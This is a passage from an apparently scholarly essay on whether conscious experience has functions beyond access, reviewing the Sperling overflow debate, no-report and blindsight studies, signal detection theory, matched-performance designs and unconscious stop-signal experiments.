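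The neuropsychologist Martha Farah objected to Schacter's model on the grounds that blindsight is always worse than normal sight. If there were a separate consciousness system, she reasoned, brain damage should sometimes cause processing to bypass it without impairing performance. Block replies that this assumes the consciousness system does no useful processing. He compares experience to the water in a hydraulic computer, which calculates by moving water through pipes and stops working if the water is drained.

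The comparison affects how to design a test. If access works through experience, even the imaginary driving simulator experiment might be impossible to run, because switching off the experience would also switch off the access.

### Kriegel on what makes a state accessible

Uriah Kriegel connects experience and access even more closely. La Manna (2017), in *The Functional Role of Phenomenal Consciousness*, describes Kriegel's view as the claim that a state is accessible in virtue of being experienced. A vase is fragile if it would break when dropped, and it would break because of how its molecules are bonded. Similarly, a state is accessible if the person could use its content when she needed it. On Kriegel's account, she could use it because she experiences the state, so experience has the role of giving people access.

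La Manna argues that Kriegel's account conflicts with global workspace theory, which he regards as well supported. If broadcasting in the workspace already makes a content available, it is unclear what experience would add. He also thinks the account implies an implausible relation between access and attention. In his view, experiments have shown that people need to attend to a content to access it.

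Kriegel could answer the objection about the workspace by saying that broadcasting a content is the same thing as experiencing it, but then the experience could not cause anything that access does not. The comparison with the vase also leaves open whether other properties could make perceptions accessible. Biscuits are fragile for different reasons than vases are. Similarly, even if experience makes human perceptions accessible, something else might do so in another creature, or in a patient with super-blindsight.

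La Manna also discusses a later version of Block's view, on which experience helps a state become accessible without guaranteeing that it will. He objects that this describes the role of some property other than experience. Suppose that strong feedback between visual areas makes a shape visible and also makes the signal easy for the rest of the brain to pick up. The strength of the signal would then explain the access, and we still wouldn't know whether experiencing the shape helped. Akagi makes the same point about the round plate, and it applies to Kriegel too.

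### Sperling's letters

It would be easier to find out what experience does if experience sometimes occurred without access. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from a study George Sperling published in 1960. In one version, he showed people nine letters, in three rows of three, for a twentieth of a second. They typically said they had seen all or most of the letters, but they could name only about half.

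Sperling then played a tone immediately after the letters disappeared. People had to report the top row after a high tone, the middle row after a medium tone and the bottom row after a low tone. They could usually name all the letters in whichever row the tone indicated, and then few or none of the others. Since they did not know the row beforehand, their brains must have kept information about nearly all nine letters until the tone. Psychologists call this brief, detailed store iconic memory.

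Block says that when he looks at such a display, he sees all or almost all of the letters as specific shapes, not as a blur. He concludes that he experiences them all together but has access to only some at a time. In the later debate, this became the claim that experience "overflows" access. Block acknowledges that people name letters one after another and might do better if they could report them all at once.

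Cohen and Dennett accept that the information survives until the tone but deny that people experience all of it. They think the brain stores most of the letters unconsciously until the tone directs attention to a row, and that before then people are conscious of a few letters and of the fact that there are others. When experimenters secretly replaced some of the letters with letter-like shapes, people still said they had seen only letters. Readers also fail to notice when a computer replaces the letters of every word except the one they are looking at with Xs, though they notice at once if the other words vanish. They seem to be aware that the other text is there but not of which letters are in it.

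These results are good evidence that people overestimate how much detail they see. But someone could have a quite specific experience of a letter-like shape and still fail to recognise that it was not a letter. And to notice that an X has replaced an "m", a reader must have kept the "m" in memory long enough to compare the two, which takes more than experiencing it.

Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, shows how general this difficulty is. People can accept everything an experiment shows about what information the brain holds and still disagree about which of that information the person experiences. He applies this to work by Lamme's group, who showed people a set of tilted rectangles for a quarter of a second and later tested whether they noticed that one had changed its tilt. A cue pointing to the relevant rectangle helped even if it appeared a full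 second after the rectangles had gone, provided it came before the test display. People seemed to hold about ten rectangles in memory with the cue and just under six without it. Their confidence predicted their accuracy about equally well in both conditions.

The Amsterdam researchers concluded that people saw the extra rectangles. Phillips objects that they measured confidence only for rectangles that the cue had already picked out, so the cue may have made the information available to judgement for the first time. He also suggests that people may never have experienced the original rectangle, and that its replacement just looked familiar or unfamiliar.

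Evidence against overflow has the same weakness. In one version of Sperling's task, the letters had different colours, and people could judge how varied the colours were even in rows they did not have to report. Other researchers then swapped the colours within those rows. People judged the variety as well as before but did not notice the swap at all, which suggests that they had not seen the individual colours. Phillips points out that both sides already agreed that the individual colours do not reach lasting memory. If so, people could not have compared the old colours with the new ones even if they had experienced them.

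### Experiences that nobody could detect

Phillips traces all this to what he calls the methodological puzzle, which Block had also described. To study experience, researchers have to begin with cases in which they are fairly sure that someone has one. They usually rely on what the person says or deliberately does, which is also their evidence of access. So every case they start with involves either both or neither, and it is unclear how they could discover one without the other. In 2012 Block bet that researchers would settle the matter within a decade, but they still disagree about it.

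Cohen and Dennett draw the stronger conclusion that theories separating experience from all function are outside science. They ask us to imagine a "perfect experiment" in which surgeons isolate the areas of a patient's brain that process colour. The areas work exactly as before but can no longer send signals to the rest of the brain. The patient looks at a red apple, recognises it as an apple, and says that he sees no colour. If red used to make him tense, it no longer does. A theory that places the experience of colour in those areas still implies that he is experiencing red. Cohen and Dennett argue that if this result could not count against the theory, no result could.

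The objection is convincing against an experience with no effects outside itself, since nobody, including the patient, could have a reason to believe in it. It is less convincing against experience without access. Cohen and Dennett count the patient's tension as a kind of access because it could affect his decisions. Phillips replies that access is defined by cognitive abilities, such as reporting a content or reasoning from it, and that emotional reactions are not among them. A patient who became tense whenever he looked at something red, without being able to say or work out why, would be affected by the colour without having access to it. Phillips also notes that it is just as unclear how anyone could confirm the opposite hypothesis, that experience requires access, and he recommends humility to both sides.

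Researchers might also use a theory that is well supported by ordinary cases to judge unusual ones. Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, compares this with water. People first identified water as a liquid, but once they knew its underlying nature they could recognise ice as water too. Researchers could likewise start with clear cases of experience, look for brain processes and abilities that regularly occur together in them, and then look for the same cluster where there is no access. If experience and access had separate clusters, Shea would take this as some evidence that one can occur without the other.

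Phillips doubts that this would work. Supporters of the workspace theory already believe in "preconscious" information, which attention could bring into the workspace but has not. They could say that one of Shea's clusters belongs to preconscious information and the other to experience and access together. Chemists had a theory that explained why ice, steam and liquid water behave as they do. No theory of experience has been as successful, so Phillips has the stronger argument, but later discoveries could change that.

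### Removing the report

A more practical approach is to study experience while asking people to report as little as possible. Researchers often use binocular rivalry, in which each eye looks at a different picture. People usually see one picture for a few seconds and then the other, although nothing on the screen has changed. They normally press a button at each switch, but in a no-report design they just watch, and the experimenters use another method to work out which picture they are seeing.

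Stefan Frässle and colleagues tracked the switches using pupil size and the small, involuntary eye movements people make when they watch something drift past. When people pressed buttons, frontal areas of the brain were more active during the switches. When they only watched, most of this frontal activity disappeared, while areas further back still responded. Phillips notes that a few frontal regions remained active, including the inferior frontal gyrus, low on the side of the frontal lobe.

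Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, typically falls sharply when participants don't have to report what they see. Activity in sensory areas stays much the same. But most of the studies without reports still find some prefrontal areas whose activity correlates with what people see. Much of the frontal activity in older experiments therefore probably reflected the task of reporting, though perhaps not all of it.

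People can have access to an experience without reporting it. Cohen and Dennett give the extreme case of a patient who is fully conscious but completely paralysed. He cannot signal what he hears, but he can attend to it and keep it in mind. The frontal activity that remains in no-report studies could therefore reflect experience, access, or consequences of access such as a shift of attention.

Jan Brascamp and colleagues tried to keep people from even noticing the switches. They showed each eye its own field of randomly moving dots, and the two fields were so alike that people could not tell when one replaced the other. They found no frontal activity linked to the switches, though Phillips mentions that their analysis could have missed finer patterns of activity. A more basic problem is that reducing access also removed their evidence of experience. If nobody can notice a switch, nobody can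 say whether it changed what the person experienced or only which eye's signal was stronger in the visual cortex.

In many rivalry studies, experimenters also record brain activity while the pictures on the screen actually alternate, and subtract it from the activity during rivalry. This is a sensible way to find out what makes perception switch, but because people see the pictures in both conditions, the subtraction would also remove any frontal activity that is necessary for seeing anything at all. Phillips concludes that finding no difference in frontal activity does not show that experience can occur without the frontal lobes.

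### The 2025 test of two theories

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on these questions, which compared the workspace theory with Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. According to Tononi's theory, consciousness is the power of a network, probably towards the back of the cortex, to influence itself as a unified whole, and it does not require attention or access. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

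The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, they watched for two rare targets. When the targets were a particular face and a particular object, for example, the letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task. The researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI, which shows where brain activity occurs, and recorded 102 with magnetoencephalography, which follows it over time. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

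One prediction concerned where the brain holds information about what people see. Using electrodes at the back of the brain, a computer could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time, compared with about 70% using prefrontal electrodes and 50% by guessing. It could also use the electrodes at the back, but not the prefrontal ones, to tell whether a face was turned left, right or forward. With magnetoencephalography, it identified the face's direction from prefrontal areas 35% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and even that may have come from signals leaking forward from the back of the brain.

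Integrated information theory also predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the experience. The researchers found this at 25 of 657 electrodes there. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when the picture appeared, but in the planned analysis none of the 655 showed both bursts. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the recordings were sensitive enough to detect a second burst, since the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the picture appeared and other parts of the brain responded when it disappeared.

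The theories also differed over which brain areas should work together. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but any synchrony there was brief. The workspace theory predicted brief communication between prefrontal areas and areas specialised for faces or objects. The electrode recordings did not show this on the planned measure, though they did on another. Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results challenge important parts of both theories and did not name a winner. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in non-human primates and mice.

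We can learn less from the study about what experience does than its size suggests. Participants saw every picture clearly, so there was no comparison with pictures they did not experience. They did not have to respond to the irrelevant pictures, but they could have thought about any of them, so access was available throughout.

The most interesting result here is that if people saw which way each face was turned, they apparently did so without any prefrontal signal about it that these methods could detect. A participant could surely have said which way the face was pointing if asked, so it would be too quick to call this experience without access, as someone who believes in overflow might. Access may also depend less on prefrontal areas than researchers often assume. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by supporters of five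 theories, Dehaene calls it a common error to identify the workspace with the prefrontal cortex, since it also includes parietal areas further back.

### One kind of consciousness with two conditions

Mudrik and colleagues think researchers debating Block's distinction are arguing about the wrong thing. Block treated experience and access as two types of consciousness, but they propose that there is only one type, with two necessary conditions. The content must have a form that could feel a particular way to the person, and some mechanism must give the rest of the system access to it. If either condition is missing, the processing is unconscious. On this view, the woman in Block's story processed the noise of the drill unconsciously before noon, unless the noise already had some influence on the rest of her thinking.

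They compare the situation with the history of colour vision, where two rival theories turned out to describe different stages of the same process. Sensory theories such as Lamme's may explain what gives an experience its particular character, while theories such as the global workspace explain how the content becomes conscious at all. The proposal would also explain why people in Sperling's experiment said they saw more than they could name. On this view, conscious perception cannot exceed access, but it can exceed report, because memory and language limit what people can say.

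One advantage of the proposal is that it avoids positing experiences that the person is unaware of having. But it rules them out by definition, so it cannot be evidence that they do not occur. A supporter of Lamme's theory will say that feedback in visual areas already produces an experience before any access, and the brain recordings would look the same on either description.

The proposal also does little to settle the claim about effects. Mudrik and colleagues say that consciousness must have some functions, because it includes access, which makes reporting possible. They add that these functions might all depend on access and not on how anything feels. An artificial system could then perform them without being conscious.

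### Effects that survive when access is reduced

Researchers can test which effects of a stimulus remain when people have less access to it. If an effect disappears, it may have depended on access, or on an experience that disappeared along with the access. If it remains, and a stimulus that people clearly do not experience produces it just as strongly, it does not require experience. If it remains when access is reduced but disappears when the experience does, that would support a role for experience. Researchers cannot usefully test whether there are experiences with no further effects, because such experiences would be undetectable.

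On Lamme's theory, the binding of visual features into objects is one candidate for an effect of experience rather than access. In a joint statement, Mudrik and colleagues more tentatively add perceptual learning. Neither has to involve reasoning or report. Emotional reactions and lasting memories are other candidates, and Block describes two possible examples involving pain.

Under hypnosis, some people say that they feel no pain from an arm in cold water, but their heart rate and blood pressure rise as they would if it hurt. Sometimes the hypnotist can also get reports of severe pain by addressing a "hidden part" of the person. Block considers the possibility that the person has pain without access to it. But the rises in heart rate and blood pressure are weak evidence of pain, because the cold might cause them even if the person felt none. If the hidden part really can report the pain,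 then it has access to the pain, and this is not a case of experience without access.

The other example comes from the Second World War, when pilots in unpressurised aircraft sometimes felt the pain of old dental work again. Two American dentists investigated by treating patients under general anaesthesia, which is thought to impair reasoning and so probably reduces access. They gave a local anaesthetic on only one side of the mouth, then drilled or pulled teeth on both sides. When they later stimulated the lining of the nose, the dental pain returned only on the side that had not been numbed.

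The drilling therefore had a lasting effect on the patients, even though they had little or no access to it at the time. Block finds it tantalising that they might have been in pain during the operation, but he acknowledges that they may have been in no pain and only formed the kind of memory that pain would have left. The local anaesthetic does not help decide between these possibilities, because it blocked the signals from the teeth as well as any pain they would have caused. A better comparison would need equally strong signals and equally little access on both sides, and some reason to think that only one side hurt.

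## Measuring awareness and making a fair comparison

Nobody has made that better comparison for toothache. Researchers have come closest with vision, because they can control what reaches the eye to within a few thousandths of a second. They still have to find out whether the person experienced the stimulus, and check that a stimulus she experienced was not simply stronger than one she didn't.

### Hiding a stimulus and checking that it worked

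Masking is a common way to hide a word or picture. Another is continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees a still picture while the other sees a constantly changing patchwork of shapes. People usually notice only the patchwork, often for many seconds. Experimenters can also make a stimulus very faint, distract people from it, or briefly disrupt the visual cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull.

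None of these methods works for every person on every trial, so experimenters have to check whether people saw the stimulus. In a forced-choice test, people must answer a question, such as whether a line was vertical or horizontal, even if they feel they are guessing. By the strictest standard, a stimulus counts as unseen only if their answers are no better than chance. A short test can easily miss a weak ability. Someone who would get 60% right in the long run has about a one in four chance of getting ten or fewer right in twenty trials.

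This standard also assumes that people who can tell two stimuli apart must be aware of them, which blindsight research called into question. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco add in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds* that people who hallucinate have experiences even though there is no stimulus to discriminate, and they think researchers should ask people what they experienced.

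The simplest way to measure awareness is to ask people whether they saw the stimulus or guessed, but a faint glimpse fits neither answer well. The Perceptual Awareness Scale therefore offers four answers: no awareness, a brief glimpse, almost clear awareness and clear awareness. People still have to decide how much they must see before they choose "a brief glimpse". They choose "no awareness" less often when experimenters fine them for missing targets than when they are fined for reporting absent ones. This happens even when they are told to describe only what they experience.

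Researchers also ask people how confident they are in their choices. People understand this question more easily than one about the quality of an experience, and their answers often agree with their reports of awareness. But confidence can come from sources other than awareness. A blindsight patient may feel confident without seeing anything because he knows from past sessions that his guesses are usually right. Some researchers have people bet money on each answer instead, but someone who hates losing may bet low even on things he saw quite well.

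The choice of measure can determine whether a result counts as unconscious perception. *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* describes an experiment in which participants varied widely in how well they could discriminate pictures they said they could not see. In those who did better, visual areas that respond to objects, faces and places carried more information about the kind of picture, but the primary visual cortex did not. A researcher who relied on participants' reports would call this unconscious perception, while one who relied on forced choices would say that many of them had probably seen something.

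### Two observers with the same eyesight

Signal detection theory explains how people who detect a stimulus equally well can still give different reports. Suppose that a faint line appears on half the trials, and Anna and Ben must say each time whether they saw one. The theory assumes that the visual system produces some evidence for a line on every trial. The amount varies at random, so an empty screen sometimes produces more evidence than a real line. For both Anna and Ben, the evidence averages 0 without a line and 1 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so both observers have a d′ of 1.

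Each observer also has a criterion, the amount of evidence needed to say yes. Anna says yes whenever the evidence is above 0.5, but Ben does so only when it is above 1.5. Anna therefore reports 69% of the lines (her hits) and also reports a line on 31% of the empty screens (her false alarms). Ben has 31% hits and 7% false alarms. An experimenter who knows only these percentages can recover d′ from them:

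d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve.

- **Anna:** 0.50 − (−0.50) = 1.0
- **Ben:** −0.50 − (−1.48) ≈ 1.0

Ben reports seeing fewer than half as many lines as Anna, but he is just as good at telling a line from an empty screen. You couldn't tell this from their percentages of correct answers, because Anna is right on 69% of trials and Ben on 62%. You could tell from a forced choice, in which they had to say which of two screens contained the line. Each could pick the screen that produced more evidence, without needing a criterion, and both would be right about 76% of the time.

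An experimenter might look for signs that Ben's brain had detected a line on trials where he denied seeing one. On those trials, the evidence is on average 0.63 higher when there was a line than when there was not. The difference on Anna's "unseen" trials is only 0.37, because she reports most of the stronger signals. A strict criterion can therefore make unconscious processing look stronger than it is. Phillips and Block discuss this in a published debate as the "problem of the criterion", meaning that people who fail to report something they can discriminate may have seen it and been cautious.

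But the calculation does not show why Ben says no, because his hits and false alarms would be the same under two different explanations. He may have the same faint experiences as Anna but be less willing to call them seeing, or his visual system may need more evidence before he experiences a line at all.

### Choosing the unaware participants afterwards

Many researchers run their main experiment on all participants, then test how well each one could detect the hidden stimulus. They analyze only those who scored at chance, and if the stimulus still affected them, the researchers conclude that it did so unconsciously. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) warns against selecting data this way.

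Suppose that everyone in a sample can detect the stimulus slightly, with a true d′ of 0.5, and that a short test measures d′ with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.4. A score of zero is 1.25 standard deviations below the true value, so about 11 people in 100 will score zero or lower by chance. They look unaware, but they can detect the stimulus as well as everyone else. If they took the test again, their average would return to about 0.5, an effect called regression to the mean. An effect of the stimulus on these 11 people would therefore not show that the stimulus can work without awareness.

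In a real sample, some people are worse than others at detecting the stimulus, so those with the lowest scores probably are less sensitive than average, but they still tend to be more sensitive than their scores suggest. How much more depends on how reliable the test is, and researchers disagree about how much of the published evidence this underestimate explains. Hassin, whose claims for unconscious processing are among the boldest, replied with two colleagues in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* (2021), using simulations to argue that Shanks had overestimated the problem. A further reply, *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection in Studies on Unconscious Processing*, disputed their argument.

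Failing to find awareness is weak evidence that there was none. *Avoiding pitfalls* (Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues, 2021) proposes using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, here that a participant knew nothing about the stimulus and that she knew something. Researchers would count her as unaware only if the data clearly favoured the first. Many participants could not be classified either way, but that seems better than calling them unaware because a short test failed to detect awareness.

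### Is blindsight unconscious?

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips argues in effect that blindsight patients are extreme versions of Ben. On his view, they have poor and unusual visual experiences in the blind field but don't report them because their criterion is very strict. Researchers measure strictness as the criterion's distance from the neutral point halfway between the two averages. This distance is 0 for Anna and 1 for Ben. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that it was about 2 for the patient GY when he had to say whether a stimulus had appeared, but about 0 when he had to say which of two intervals contained it. Someone with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 2 would report only 7% of the stimuli but still choose the right interval about 76% of the time.

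This explanation fits GY's results for moving stimuli well, because his sensitivity in the two tasks agreed as closely as the theory predicts. But for stationary stimuli, he did better in the forced choices than his yes-or-no answers implied, even after allowing for his criterion. Phillips adopts Azzopardi and Cowey's later suggestion that GY's criterion shifted from trial to trial. If the criterion varies as much as the evidence does, a true d′ of 1 looks like 0.7 in the yes-or-no task, while forced-choice performance is unaffected.

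Navindra Persaud and Cowey tried to avoid the problem by asking GY to say where a striped patch was *not*. In his normal field he got better at this as the contrast rose. In his blind field he increasingly chose the place where the patch was. At high contrast he did so 62% of the time, compared with 64% when he was supposed to choose it. They concluded that the information must be unconscious, because he could not help following it. Phillips replies that GY may have followed a sensible rule of choosing the other place when he saw the patch and answering as usual when he didn't. If he had a strict criterion for counting the patch as seen, he would seldom choose the other place, so he would make the same mistakes.

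Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that general caution cannot explain GY's behaviour. They rely partly on the experiment that Persaud, Davidson and colleagues describe in *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight*. GY was about equally accurate in both visual fields but seldom reported seeing anything in the blind one. He was just as willing to bet on his answers in the blind field, so he was not generally more timid there, but his bets were a poorer guide to which answers were right. Michel and Lau add that normal observers find it hard to keep different criteria for different places on a screen.

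Phillips thinks equal accuracy does not show that the two sides of GY's vision are alike. A colour-blind person can tell that a traffic light means stop from its position, and a person who cannot recognise shapes can tell from its colour, so they are equally accurate but see different things. Vision in the blind field might similarly be so odd that GY hesitates to call it seeing. Michel and Lau object that a vague feeling that something happened cannot explain how he knows what it was. If GY relies on an experience to distinguish a vertical line from a horizontal one, the experience must differ between the two. They also point out that after years of such tests he still could not learn to judge his accuracy trial by trial, though people do learn to use other strange experiences.

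The dispute is about what a criterion is. Phillips treats GY's criterion as a matter of what GY is willing to report. Michel and Lau think there is also a perceptual criterion, an amount of activity that the visual system must exceed before the person has any experience. Brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but this doesn't give people faint experiences of elephants. Some evidence suggests that a perceptual criterion can move. In one illusion, an extra beep makes people see an extra flash, and the data show this as a change of criterion even though people seem to see something different. If GY's perceptual criterion is very high, his data could show a strict criterion because he actually sees nothing.

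Michel and Lau also use this idea to explain why GY's answers were erratic only for stationary stimuli. Most people can base their answers on whether they see something. GY can do the same with moving stimuli, because he is sometimes aware of movement in his blind field, but with a stationary stimulus he has no experience to keep his answers consistent. Phillips could say instead that GY has had more practice with movement. Michel and Lau reply that there is no evidence that patients use the blind field in everyday life, let alone that they use it more for moving things.

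Phillips has shown that blindsight is not the clean example of perception without experience that textbooks describe. But he has not shown that the missing experiences are there, because we would also expect a strict criterion from someone who lacks them. For the same reason, Michel and Lau have not shown that the experiences are absent. They do raise an objection that anyone who agrees with Phillips needs to answer. If every change of criterion is merely a change in what people are willing to say, no experiment could show that awareness differs when sensitivity is the same.

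### Looking for blindsight in healthy people

If unconscious discrimination were common, it should be possible to produce it in people with normal brains. Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes even for visually masked stimuli*, found no sign of it. They measured confidence with a procedure that did not depend on how willing people were to say they felt confident. If people could discriminate a stimulus without being aware of it, their accuracy should improve without their feeling any surer, but confidence and accuracy appeared together. Participants did as well as an ideal observer who used all the available evidence to judge both the stimulus and the chance of being right. Peters and Lau concluded that people who can discriminate a stimulus better than chance are probably conscious of it. They also surveyed experts, most of whom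 said there was no convincing evidence of unconscious discrimination in such conditions but believed in it anyway.

*Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* extends the negative result to faces, which some researchers had thought especially likely to be perceived unconsciously. More recently, supporters of the full Perceptual Awareness Scale have argued that people who report no experience also perform at chance. They attribute most earlier findings to the contrary to yes-or-no ratings or to selecting the "unaware" trials afterwards, which also produces regression to the mean.

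These results rely on confidence or report as a sign of experience, and they do not rule out unconscious effects that people could never use to make a choice. They also do not contradict Michel and Lau, who regard true blindsight as a rare result of brain damage. But they make it risky to assume that a masked stimulus was unconscious because people said they were guessing.

### Making the two stimuli equally good

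Even with a perfect measure of awareness, a fair comparison would be difficult because the stimuli people see are usually stronger than those they miss. A driver who sees a branch on a dark road can usually also say where it is and tell it from a snake. A driver who misses it has probably picked up less information, and may steer worse for that reason alone.

Comparing only the correct answers from seen and unseen trials does not make the comparison fair, because the information behind those answers can still differ greatly. Suppose that people either know the answer or guess with a 50% chance of being right, and that they are right on 90% of seen trials and 60% of unseen ones. About one in nine of the correct answers on seen trials will then be lucky guesses, compared with two in three on unseen trials.

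A matched-performance design tries to equalize the information people have before they answer, by finding two conditions in which they are equally accurate but differ in reported awareness or confidence. Morales and colleagues explain how this is possible with an example in which people must decide which of two stimuli appeared. In one condition, the evidence averages −1 for the first stimulus and +1 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1. In the other, the averages double to −2 and +2, and the standard deviation doubles to 2. The averages are two standard deviations apart in both conditions, so people are right 84% of the time in each. But if they feel confident only when the evidence is beyond −2 or +2, they will be confident on about 16% of trials in the first condition and 52% in the second. To do this with real stimuli, experimenters can show more moving dots while keeping the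 same proportion moving together.

### Lau and Passingham's experiment

Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham matched performance in another way in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006). They flashed a white square or diamond on a black screen for about a thirtieth of a second. A mask followed, with a central hole that fitted around either shape. People said which shape had appeared, and then whether they had seen it or guessed.

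In this kind of masking, called metacontrast, accuracy can be the same at a short delay between target and mask as at a long one, and the method depends on this. The mask has little effect if it appears together with the target or much later. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception and visual consciousness* puts the strongest effect at delays of roughly 20 to 80 milliseconds, depending on what people look for. Accuracy therefore falls and then rises again as the delay increases. Lau and Passingham found that people identified the shapes about equally well at 33 and 100 milliseconds, but more often said they had only guessed when the delay was shorter. The researchers called this "relative blindsight".

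Lau and Passingham also scanned people's brains during the task. Many areas were more active when people answered correctly than when they made mistakes, but only a region towards the side of the prefrontal cortex was more active at the delay with more reported awareness than at the other delay. Bownds (2006), in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness*, notes that parietal activity did not differ, although earlier studies had often linked it to consciousness. Some of that earlier parietal activity may have reflected better performance.

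Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, argue that people were doing different tasks at the short and long delays. At the short delay, the target and mask blend into a single image. The target does not quite fill the hole in the mask, so four small black triangles remain around it. People can work out the shape from the triangles, but they may not want to say they saw it. At the long delay, they see the shape itself.

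Jannati and Di Lollo first repeated the experiment with 30 students and got the same result. Then they gave 22 others a task in which the useful clue was the same at every delay. The target was two columns of dots, and people had to say which column was missing a dot. Two pairs of delays produced equal accuracy, and within each pair reported awareness was also about equal. In a third experiment, they changed one instruction, asking people to press "seen" if they *thought* they saw the target, not only if they *actually* saw it. Reports of seeing rose considerably, but accuracy did not.

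The dot task differs from the original in more than its clue, so the absence of the effect there is not conclusive. But the triangles are a good explanation of the original result, and there is another reason to doubt it. Balsdon and Azzopardi also repeated the experiment, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, and the effect disappeared when they measured performance with a forced choice that removed response bias. Later researchers have reported similar differences in confidence with stimuli that do not have this flaw, so the design does not depend on the squares and diamonds.

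### What equal accuracy leaves unequal

Equal accuracy on one task does not guarantee equal information. People might tell a square from a diamond equally well at both delays, yet find it easier at one delay to tell whether any shape appeared. Morales and colleagues point out that experimenters can never test every such ability. A difference in performance on a later task may therefore be due to an ability they did not measure.

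Matching can also hide an effect of experience. If experience improves discrimination, making discrimination equal cancels that benefit, and the experiment can detect only other effects of experience. Morales and colleagues say that a supporter of the workspace theory could object on these grounds. A finding of no difference would then be evidence against those other effects, but it wouldn't show that experience doesn't help people tell the stimuli apart.

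Most of these experiments also compare two intermediate levels of awareness. Making a fairly clear experience clearer might have quite different effects from going from no experience to a faint one. Morales and colleagues accept that the existing studies are better suited to testing the first change. If greater clarity does not improve some ability, a faint experience may already have been enough, or even the clearer experience may have been too weak to help.

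The most serious gap in the case for the claim about experience is that equal accuracy does not guarantee equal access. Someone who says she saw the diamond can tell others about it and think about it in a way that someone who believes she guessed may not be able to. The design therefore comes closer to separating awareness from signal quality than to separating experience from access.

Whatever causes the difference in awareness, such as the mask, the number of dots or a brain injury, may also have effects of its own. Morales and colleagues suggest combining experiments that have different flaws. One experiment might show people the same faint picture on every trial, so that only their awareness and accuracy varied. Another might use different pictures but keep accuracy equal. An effect that accompanied awareness in both experiments would be harder to explain by the picture or accuracy alone.

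## Does experience make control more flexible?

A driver on a familiar road can change gear and follow the bends without much thought. If a diversion sign appears, she has to leave her usual route, and it seems natural to suppose that she must consciously see the sign first. Psychologists call this kind of adjustment cognitive control. Kunde, Reuss and Kiesel (2012) describe it in *Consciousness and cognitive control* as the processes that prepare the mind to treat stimuli in a particular way and that change this preparation when events require it.

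According to the flexible-control version of the claim, only information that people experience can change what they do in this way. An unseen stimulus should not be able to prepare people for a different task, make them hold back a response or lead them to change strategy. Nor should they be able to use the result of one unconscious step of reasoning in the next. The claim requires people to be aware of the event that calls for control, such as the sign, but not of the controlling itself. As Kunde and colleagues point out, we barely notice ourselves focusing our attention or getting ready for a task.

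### Why workspace theorists expected a limit

On the workspace theory, a specialised system in the brain can process a stimulus unconsciously and trigger a practised response to it. Cognitive control is harder because it requires changing how several systems work together. A stimulus that never reaches the workspace stays within the system that processes it, so it should not be able to make such a change. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache concluded in 2001 that an unconscious stimulus should not be able to alter goal-directed processing of this kind from one trial to the next.

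Confirming their prediction would not separate the effects of experience from those of access. A failed prediction would be more informative, because if an unseen stimulus can trigger a kind of control, that control requires neither experience of the stimulus nor full access to it.

### Unseen signals to stop

Cancelling a movement at the last moment seems a good example of control. In *Dissociable Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Conscious and Unconscious Control of Behavior*, van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues had students press a button to show which way an arrow pointed. A word appeared shortly after the arrow. The students had to hold back the press if the word was STOP and carry on if it was another word, such as BLUF. On half the trials, strings of letters masked the word.

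The students held back on 54% of trials with a visible STOP. The researchers kept this rate near half by adjusting how soon the word appeared. A masked STOP hardly ever prevented the press, but it did slow people down. In the second session, it delayed the slower half of their responses by about 26 milliseconds. If the unseen word started the normal stopping process, the delay should appear in these slower responses, because that process takes about 300 milliseconds, too long to affect the quickest presses. In *Dissociating consciousness from inhibitory control* (2009), an earlier study by the same group, masked stop signals occasionally prevented the response altogether.

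When the students had to say after each trial whether a masked STOP had appeared, they never reported one. When they had to choose between STOP and the other word, four of the 19 beat chance, and the researchers left them out. The other 15 averaged 52.4%, and their scores were so close together that the excess over 50% is unlikely to be luck. They could have reached that score by clearly seeing the word on about 5% of trials and guessing on the rest. In that case they should have stopped on about 2.6% of trials, but in the second session they stopped on only 0.14%. Clear glimpses therefore do not explain the slowing, though very faint ones might.

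Practice is another possible explanation. The students saw hundreds of visible STOP signals, so the word may have come to trigger stopping as a reflex. In *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition*, Wokke, van Gaal and colleagues (2011) tried to rule this out by setting the stop signal anew on every trial. A visible cue showed participants whether a square or a diamond meant "don't press". A masked square or diamond then appeared, followed by a visible one that they had to respond to. When asked to identify the masked shape, the 24 participants in the analysis did no better than chance (49.3% correct).

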